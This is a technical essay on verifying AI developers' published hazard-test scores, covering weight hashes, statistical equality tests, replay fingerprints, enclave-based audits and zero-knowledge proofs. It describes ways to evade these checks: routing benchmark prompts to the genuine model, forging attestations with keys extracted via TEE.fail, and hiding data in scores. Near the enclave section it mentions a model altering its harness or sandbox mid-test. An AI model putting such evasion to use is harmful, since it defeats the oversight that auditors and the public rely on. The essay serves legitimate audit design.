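One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. A zero means they found no public evidence, and they stress that it doesn't imply misconduct.

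Contracts make outside checks harder still. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it by name. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. An academic who repeats a hazard test is less obviously a competitor, but has no assurance that a company would agree. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. Cohere had the best score relative to the questions that applied to it, so a company can disclose a lot and still forbid outsiders to check its claims.

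### Committing to the whole system

A developer could tie a score to a model with a commitment, in four steps:

1. Before the test, it computes the hash of the weights, $H(W)$.
2. It publishes this code with the model's name, so that a changed model has a visibly different code.
3. It prints the code beside every score, for example "10 dangerous answers to 500 prompts, model 7f3a…".
4. It attaches the code to the answers it serves, and a verifier checks later that the committed model produced them.

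Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that such codes are practical, and they write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served model is identical to the tested one. That is true only if Replicate runs the model that the hash identifies. A hash in an API response is just text, so a dishonest server can send the right hash with an answer from the wrong model. The first three steps are easy and need few resources, and most work in this field concerns the fourth.

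A plain hash of secret weights doesn't reveal the model's size, design or training data. But anyone who already has a file can check whether it matches the hash. This check would expose a developer who had renamed someone else's open-weight model, and it would also let a thief confirm that a stolen copy was genuine. If the hash changes, the public can tell that the weights changed, but not whether the developer altered one number or retrained the whole model.

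Committing to the weights alone leaves large gaps. Software can round the weights as it loads them, so each number takes up 4 bits of memory instead of 16. This rounding, called quantisation, saves money. The file on disk and its hash stay the same, but the model that answers is different and may behave differently. In some experiments in *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues quantised the weights this way with a single start-up setting. Of the seven hosting companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, only Together AI published the number format it used for each model.

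The system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message, can change the answers just as easily. So can a filter. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply, so the same weights could have two different dangerous-answer rates. The developer should therefore commit to each part separately and then hash the list:

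$$ID = H\big(c_{\text{weights}},\, c_{\text{format}},\, c_{\text{prompt}},\, c_{\text{filters}},\, c_{\text{settings}}\big)$$

Each $c$ is the commitment to one part. A plain hash is enough for the weights, but the shorter items need the added random number. Without it, an outsider could identify the number format by hashing the few common ones, or hash a leaked system prompt to check whether it was genuine. If the developer publishes the whole list, the public can see which part changed, and an auditor can inspect the prompt without receiving the weights.

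The drawback is that the identity code changes with every small edit. Developers adjust filters often, sometimes to stop a new attack, and a new code can't be used to check whether the old 2% still holds. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring a full retest after a large shift in test results or a new dangerous ability, updated documentation after a measurable drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts, and a logged notice after a change to a component such as a filter. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a developer could tune its model to stay within them on the fixed prompts while its answers to other prompts changed.

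### Comparing answers with reference answers

Outsiders who don't have the weights can still test whether two sources of answers behave alike. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to an API, several times each. They then counted the positions at which two answers had the same token (a word or a piece of a word). If $k$ is that count, $y$ and $y'$ are two trusted answers to a prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ are two API answers to it, the distance between the sources is

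$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. When both sources run the same model, a mixed pair agrees as often as a pair from one source, and $D$ is close to zero. Suppose pairs from the same source share 12 tokens on average and mixed pairs share only 9. Then $D$ is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

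Gao and colleagues used ten answers to each of 25 prompts and allowed false alarms in 5% of tests. Their median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%, across several kinds of quantisation and a watermark. In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. At the 1% false-alarm rate they used for the audit, chance would explain less than one of these. Answers from one of Perplexity's services differed from those of the Llama model Perplexity claimed to serve about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say the company did not see the results before publication. A different distribution of answers isn't necessarily worse, and the test can't distinguish a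 cost-saving trick from a software bug.

The same test can expose dishonest resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", services that claim to provide access to official models. On two benchmarks, answers from the model that one service sold as GPT-5 differed statistically from the official model's. The paper warns that passing the test wouldn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

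A provider that expects a test can also evade it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version of it. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the equality test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. On smaller models, the test caught the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time even when that version gave every answer. This is far below the figure that Gao and colleagues report, perhaps partly because theirs also covers cruder changes that are easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a later audit, with 16 models, designed to detect full substitution and to estimate the share of answers substituted.

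Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. This check became much less accurate when a system prompt told other companies' models to call themselves Llama.

An outsider has no trusted copy of a model with secret weights to compare the API against. Gao and colleagues suggest using the API's own earlier answers as the reference, which reveals changes over time. An evaluator who runs an official hazard test could also save a few hundred ordinary answers from the tested system that day, then compare them each month with the public API's answers to the same prompts. The prompts would have to stay secret. This would be cheap and would loosely tie the published 2% figure to the model in use, but it would miss small changes to the model and cases where a small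 share of requests goes to a different one.

### Replaying answers with the weights

A party that holds the weights, such as an auditor, can run a user's prompt through the committed model and compare the result with the answer the user received. Even honest providers would fail a test that required an exact match. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly.

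The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's answer depends on billions of such additions, and their order varies with the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later tokens may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs. Special software can make replay exact, but only if the verifier uses the same type of chip and the same program as the provider.

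A replay check has to accept harmless rounding differences and still catch a changed model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the model's activations. While the model generates an answer, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer at every 32nd token, because large values are the least affected by rounding. The provider then packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with those in the fingerprint.

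In their main setting, Ong and colleagues accept an answer if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in scale and two finer limits are also met. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 such mismatches, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response produced at least 67. The method made no errors in their tests of swapped models, altered prompts and reduced precision (16 bits where the verifier expected 32). The margin separating 16-bit from 8-bit versions was much smaller, and they expect minor prompt edits and light retraining to be much harder to detect.

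A provider could also cheat by having a small model write the answer, running the large model over the finished text once, and submitting the genuine fingerprints. This costs much less than writing with the large model, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time.

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can recreate it. For each possible token $i$, with logit $\ell_i$, noise $g_i$ and temperature $T$, the verifier computes

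$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \delta = \max_i z_i - z_t$$

where $t$ is the token that the provider actually sent. If the verifier would have picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero, as it was for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. If the verifier's favourite has a total of 9.1 and the provider's token has 9.0, $\delta$ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A gap of 4 would be very hard to explain that way. One token proves little, so the verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs.

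Karvonen and colleagues report that this detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for deception detectors, and 0.5 means guessing. A verifier who accuses companies of cheating needs a stricter figure, based only on alarm settings that wrongly flag honest providers at most 1% of the time. The table gives this figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

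| Change to the served model | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The method never detected the temperature change here because honest runs on different chips varied too much. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change.

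A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs far less text. On the same model, it reached 0.985 by the stricter measure for 4-bit weights after two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the large model wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions for critical applications.

Another test applied Token-DiFR to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness turned off so that no seed was needed. Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. The other three differed more, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A commitment to the weights alone would not reveal a change in the template. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the genuine model only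 when a customer turns randomness off.

All of these replay methods require the weights, so they work well for open-weight models and for a developer checking its own servers. For a secret model, the developer would have to give the weights to an auditor, let a sealed machine do the replay, or produce a cryptographic proof for each answer, which still takes a lot of computation for large models.

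### How many answers to check

A verifier doesn't need to replay everything. Suppose a share $q$ of all answers comes from another model and the verifier picks $n$ answers at random. By the same arithmetic as for a run of safe answers to hazard prompts, the chance that at least one of them is a substitute is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For $q$ = 5% and $n$ = 59, this is $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 95\%$. A share ten times smaller takes about ten times as many checks for the same probability. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers the provider serves.

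The provider must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check, or it could use the genuine model for those alone. It is safest for the provider to commit to a complete log of its answers before the verifier chooses which to check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers whose owners it didn't need to trust, used TOPLOC in a similar way. The owners had to submit fingerprints for all their work without knowing which pieces the project would check, and they lost their reward if a check failed. A commercial developer could still leave answers from a substitute model out of its log. Users could catch this if they kept their answers and could look them up in the log, but letting a verifier read the log would also expose other users' conversations.

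The figure of 59 also depends on a perfect check. If each check detects a substitute only half the time, the verifier needs 119 answers. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest provider has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks, so a single failure can't prove substitution. The verifier needs either a more reliable check or a rule that several answers must fail before it concludes that the provider substituted a model.

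Token-DiFR fits this scheme poorly when the change is subtle. It needs up to 10,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the working memory, which is much more than a typical answer contains. If the verifier averages over many answers and only 5% of them come from a substitute, the signal is diluted twentyfold. Activation fingerprints suit random checks better because they can be used to test a single answer. Ong and colleagues could detect a swap to an entirely different model from one fingerprint, so 59 checks is a realistic number for that kind of swap.

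### Escrow and delayed release

A developer could combine several of these tools so that anyone could eventually check the 2%, even though the weights are secret at release. It would publish an identity hash in the name of every version it serves and run the model with software that allows exact replay. It would record the official safety test inside an enclave, with the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation of what ran. Finally, it would place a copy of the tested system in escrow with a third party, which would release it on terms fixed in advance. The release might come once public models exceed the old one on every risk the developer tracks.

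The published hash prevents the developer from later claiming that it had tested or served some other version. Nobody can use it to check individual answers without the weights. Exact replay also requires the old software and the right chips, which may be hard to find years later. Without them, a verifier would have to use a tolerant method such as Token-DiFR.

The recorded test ties the score to the hash and stops the developer from dropping bad answers or changing them afterwards. But a developer could run the recorded test several times and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the developer would have to announce each run before starting it, or the enclave would have to keep a count that the developer can't reset. The record also covers only the test, so to show that the same model served the public, users or auditors would need to save answers with their hashes, and the seeds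 if the answers were random, so that someone could replay them after the release.

Escrow makes a false claim risky, because the developer knows that anyone will be able to recompute the hash and replay the test after the release. This works only if the release happens, so the terms have to say who decides that public models have caught up and what evidence counts. A developer that has changed its mind would have a strong incentive to dispute that decision. The escrow holder also becomes a target for thieves. Releasing the weights is irreversible, too. People could remove the safeguards, and a model that looked harmless beside its successors might have abilities that nobody had tested. Releasing the weights only to a regulator or a few auditors would avoid most of this danger, but the public would again have to trust someone else's inspection.

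The check would also come late, so if the 2% was false, the public might find out only after years of using the model. Delayed release can deter a company that expects to still exist when the weights come out, but it is less likely to deter one that is short of money or thinks the race it is in will soon be over. An auditor who holds the weights could use random replay to catch a substitution within days, as long as the developer is willing to hand them over.

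## Running the tests inside sealed hardware

An auditor needs the developer's weights to replay answers, and a developer has to see the auditor's private questions to run the test itself. Running the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a processor, could avoid both disclosures. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers went from a trial run with a small public model to a test of a commercial one. During the same period, other researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the enclave's protection with cheap equipment.

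### What an attestation proves

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how attestation lets outsiders find out which software an enclave is running. The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The chipmaker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

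As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it. For example, the firmware hashes the operating system, which hashes the program that will run the test. The processor then signs a report containing these hashes, called measurements. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated, so only this enclave can read what a user encrypts with that key.

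*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives such a report. The signature must trace back to the chipmaker's certificate. The measurements must match those of software the recipient trusts. The report must also contain a random number the recipient has just sent; otherwise, a dishonest operator could reuse an old report from an honest machine.

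A measurement is a string of digits, so the recipient needs a way to tell which program it stands for. If the program has a reproducible build, everyone who compiles its public source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. An auditor can read the source, compile it, and compare the hash with the one in the report. Without a reproducible build, the auditor would know that the software hadn't changed but not what it did. The lowest layers, such as the firmware of the chip's security processor, are closed source, so everyone has to trust the chipmaker for those.

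An attestation, like any other check of the calculation, can't show whether the test was a good measure of danger. Bicakci makes the same point about AI that scores grant applications. There, an attestation certifies that the right model and rules were used on an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

### From sealed test to signed result

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that runs from the start of the enclave to the answers that customers receive. (A research system called Laminator uses enclaves in a similar way for claims about training.) The test itself takes five steps:

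1. The enclave boots from a public software image and generates a new pair of keys.
2. It publishes an attestation containing its measurements and its public key, which the developer and the auditor both check.
3. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test code and the questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops the model's code or the auditor's from tampering with the rest of the software.
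5. The enclave publishes a single combined result and a second attestation in a public log, and then shuts down.

The second attestation has roughly this form:

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\, H(W),\, H(T),\, R\big)$$

Here $m$ stands for the enclave's measurements, $W$ for the weights, $T$ for the test code and questions, and $R$ for the result. Anyone can then look up a model's hash and a test's hash in the log and see that the model scored 2% on that test. Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the result to the model and the test, but their pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test. A working version would have to sign $R$ as well, or someone could replace the result before it reached the log.

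The log could also help detect a developer who repeats the test and publishes only the best score. The enclave publishes its first attestation before it receives any data, so five attempts would leave five entries. However, these entries don't identify the model, and an operator who controls the network might be able to block them.

To connect the score to the model in use, the developer has to serve its customers from enclaves too. Each enclave downloads the test's attestation from the log, hashes the weights it receives, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the attestation. Each answer comes with a signature covering the hash of the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could use this signature to prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it. This would link the score to the model much more strongly than comparing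 samples of answers, but the developer would have to move its public service onto suitable hardware. Bicakci reports that Microsoft already runs language models this way, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

Schnabl and colleagues also let the developer test a quantised version of a model when the original doesn't fit in the enclave. An enclave quantises the full model and signs a statement proving that the smaller version came from it. They suggest that this can convince others that a test of the smaller version is a valid approximation. But if customers use the full model, the signed score is still for a different version from the one they use.

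### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

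| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline cost for its method is 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU. That ratio matches the four-core run without an enclave, which cost $2.61 compared with $0.12 on the GPU. With the enclave, the cost rises to $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost.

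Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. With the same number of cores, the model ran only about 10% slower inside the enclave, but the price per token roughly doubled because Amazon requires a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave.

For a serious test, the delay would matter more than the price. Suppose an auditor wanted 200-token answers to all 12,000 private prompts in one language of AILuminate, MLCommons' hazard benchmark. Generating them would take about 15 days and cost $139 at the prototype's speed, compared with a little over three hours and about $3 on the GPU. Several enclaves could share the work, but a model much larger than Llama-3.1-8B would be slower still.

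The 4-bit model also did worse than the 16-bit one on general knowledge. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a shorter context, the amount of text the model can take into account. The scoring program couldn't read about a tenth of the enclave run's answers, which explains some of the lost points. Without those answers, the run scored 57.4%. The rates of toxic answers were almost the same, 12 out of 500 in the enclave and 13 out of 500 on the GPU. That is encouraging for the use of stand-ins, but the standard error of a 2.4% rate with 500 prompts is about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest difference between the two versions.

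Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times the cost of ordinary GPU use.

### From a rehearsal to a commercial model

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU that could join an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that used one. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential test. Neither side put confidential material at risk, and the outside researcher could see the model's full design.

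In the pilot, agreeing on the calculation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The machines accounted for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people took up the rest. Participants asked for something simpler to check, like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

*Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, describes the first use of the method with a confidential model and a confidential test. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. It ran on Google's cloud in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX enclave technology, with one H100 GPU. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the uploads and approvals.

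AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, ran the first test with MLCommons prompts from a reserve of AILuminate questions that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

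With PySyft, either party can start the enclave. Whoever starts it can also switch it off but has no other special power. Each party can upload a mock version of its model or test so that the other can write compatible code. The enclave runs the real calculation only after both parties have approved the code, and they agree beforehand on who receives the result.

### Keeping hidden code from leaking the questions

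Approving code is difficult when some of it is secret. The program that runs a commercial model can contain trade secrets, but without reading it, an evaluator can't tell whether it copies the test questions to the developer.

Trask, Messing and colleagues propose a way around this. A program that runs a language model consists of many small operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which come from public libraries like PyTorch. Only the way the developer combines these operations is secret. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive lines, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that these lines use only operations from an approved list. The list includes adding tables of numbers but excludes opening a network connection or writing data somewhere from which another program could send them out. The evaluator receives the redacted program with an attestation that the hidden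 lines passed this check. Evaluators can hide parts of their own test code from the developer in the same way.

The list can't prevent leaks through the result. For example, test code that can read the weights could hide a few of them in the later decimal places of a score. One rounded percentage leaves little room for this, but thousands of written answers leave much more, so both parties have to limit what the result contains.

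### How far the Gemini test kept its promise

The restriction on hidden code did not fully apply to Gemini. Google's software relied on proprietary operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering for this project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, and it knowingly accepted this. The paper describes "cryptographic guarantees" that the prompts stayed secret from the model's owner, but AVERI also had to trust Google code it could not examine.

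AVERI also had to rely on Google for the attestation. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can reproduce the exact file. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

*Double Blind Evals* assumes that a cloud company and a chipmaker would have to work together to break an enclave. In the pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, and it was the party AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. A stricter test would use another company's cloud and verification service. The developer would then have to let its weights leave its own cloud, which Google did not have to do with Gemini in the pilot.

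The enclave also released more than combined scores, which are all the evaluator receives in the paper's general design. AVERI decrypted Gemini's answers, and its staff judged them. This probably revealed little, since Google already sells access to the model and a customer could collect similar answers. Releasing answers would matter more for an unreleased model, because someone could use them to train a copy through distillation. Human judges avoid some of the errors that judge models make, but these judges worked outside the enclave. An attestation could therefore cover at most the answers, and a reader would have to trust AVERI's marking.

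*Double Blind Evals* demonstrates a way to check a model's score but doesn't report Gemini's. It also doesn't describe a way to link the tested weights to the answers Google's customers receive. It states that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, but this number comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and was not measured in the test. The 2024 pilot also took its figure of under 5% from another source. The overhead is probably far below that of the Nitro prototype, but nobody has shown how large it is for a full hazard test of a commercial model.

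Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make tests of dangerous models safer. They write that if a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But in the procedure they describe, the enclave measures each layer as it loads, so it would need to keep measuring after loading to catch a change made during the test.

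### Attacks that break the seal

An attacker who compromises an enclave may be able to read the weights or the test questions, or may obtain the key that signs attestations. A stolen key is especially dangerous for public disclosures, because its holder can make an invented score look verified.

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack on current server enclaves from Intel and AMD. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot to watch the encrypted data passing through. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) report that their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that passed every official check as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software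 that was not running in an enclave.

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. Intel explains that the processor and the GPU form separate enclaves, each with its own attestation service. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a different computer while the work ran without protection. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the processor and GPU belong to the same machine, and a forged processor report can fake that evidence.

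In the running example, a dishonest developer could extract the key from one of its own servers and, without running the committed model, sign a report that the model had a dangerous-answer rate of 2%. The signature would be genuine, so a verifier who checked only the certificates and measurements would accept the report.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that they worked only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with the current type. He adds that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the operating system. This is an obstacle for an intruder, but a server's owner normally has that control.

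*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Fixing this requires a change to the processor. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but Chuang and colleagues note that those enclaves could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted the weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Even at 4 bits per parameter, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it needs the larger but weaker kind of enclave.

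The chipmakers don't regard such attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. SecurityWeek reported that the two companies responded similarly to Battering RAM. Intel added that an encryption feature in some of its Xeon processors could provide extra protection and urged customers to secure their machines physically. The researchers behind Battering RAM confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the flaw. AMD did release firmware mitigations for a different physical attack in December 2025, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also calls that attack out of scope.

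The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded building and trusts the owner to keep intruders out, but much less helpful for checking an AI developer's claims, because the developer may own the building. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before these attacks became public, expected memory encryption to stop a physical attacker. *Double Blind Evals* still says that a cloud provider who inspected the memory could not recover the data, citing AMD and Google documents from 2020 and 2023. TEE.fail had already shown otherwise for TDX, the Intel technology used in the Gemini test. There is no sign that Google tampered with its machines, but AVERI could not have relied on the hardware alone to prevent tampering.

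Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that let a malicious cloud host read and alter protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips using software alone. Verifiers normally deal with software flaws by rejecting reports from unpatched machines. As the paper's title suggests, this may not help once the root secret has been extracted, and the safest response is probably to reject all chips of that generation.

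Other weaknesses reveal less. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises research that traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine was using, without claiming to read the contents directly. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, found that they protect most of the data but not always the information around it. For example, some messages between the processor and the GPU were encrypted, but details of the message queue were not. Tinfoil (2026), a company that promotes enclaves for AI audits, considers even the size of the weights or of the serving code highly sensitive. Encryption doesn't normally hide a file's size, so the machine's operator could learn roughly how large a secret model is.

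Verifiers can reduce the risk of physical attacks by accepting reports only from approved chips in known locations. Chuang and colleagues say that some blockchain projects began introducing such checks after learning of TEE.fail. The checks don't repair the chips, and the verifier then has to trust whoever guards the building. For an AI test, the best choice would be to have a cloud company with no stake in the score run it on machines that both sides had identified beforehand. Even that may not be enough against a government determined to cheat. Ansari reviewed ways to govern models in use and rated none as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

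Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several chipmakers. A forger would then have to break all of them to produce a consistent false score. But every enclave would hold the weights and questions, so a thief could steal them by breaking any one.

### Models that need many GPUs

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes, so they alone would fill 25 H100s. At 4 bits, they would need seven. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond a trillion parameters, so the Gemini test, which used a single GPU, did not reach the scale at which claims about the most dangerous abilities matter most.

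In June 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential GPUs had no multi-GPU support. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode that attaches one GPU to each confidential virtual machine and allows several of these machines on one server. A tester can therefore run several copies of a small model, but can't combine the GPUs' memory to run a large one. *Double Blind Evals* lists large clusters of GPUs with encrypted connections between them as the next milestone. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a mutually confidential test of a model spread across many GPUs.

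Besides extra hardware, such a test would need every processor and GPU to prove its identity, and the system to show that they all belonged to the same protected group. The GPUs also exchange data constantly while a model is running. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of this traffic could reveal proprietary information, even if nobody could read the data. A developer could avoid these problems by testing a smaller or heavily quantised version of the model on one GPU, but the attested score would then apply only to that version.

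## Proving a score with cryptography

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier no longer has to trust a chipmaker or whoever guards the building. The developer runs the hazard test on its own machines and proves mathematically that the committed weights gave the reported result. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without the weights. Until recently, generating such proofs was far too slow for large models. A leading system of 2024 could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters, but by November 2026 a prototype could prove answers from a 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

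With a proof, the developer sees the verifier's questions, which an enclave would hide. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes one such proof system, notes that the provider sees every prompt in plain text. An auditor with a private test set can still get a trustworthy result by having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions. But the developer could then train its next model on those questions, so the auditor needs new ones for every test.

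### From a model run to equations

Language models consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which equations can describe exactly. The developer goes through five steps:

1. It publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers.
3. It runs the model on each prompt and keeps the intermediate numbers.
4. It proves, for each answer, that these hidden numbers satisfy the equations and that the weights among them match the commitment.
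5. It proves that the published score follows from the answers.

A tiny piece of a model might have inputs 5 and 4 and secret weights 3 and −2, so its output is 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7. The developer writes this computation as the equations $a = 5w_1$, $b = 4w_2$ and $y = a + b$, and proves that it knows values of $w_1$, $w_2$, $a$ and $b$ that satisfy them and give $y = 7$. For steps that aren't simple sums or products, such as turning scores into probabilities, the developer uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that each hidden input-output pair appears in it.

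The difficulty is the number of equations. *NanoZK* counts more than 100 million multiplications in one pass of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. No verifier could check every equation for a large model, so the proof relies on random checks. Suppose the developer claims that a table of numbers $C$ is the product of two others, $A$ and $B$. The verifier can choose a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

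$$C r = A(B r)$$

If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, the test takes about 75 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes 125 billion.

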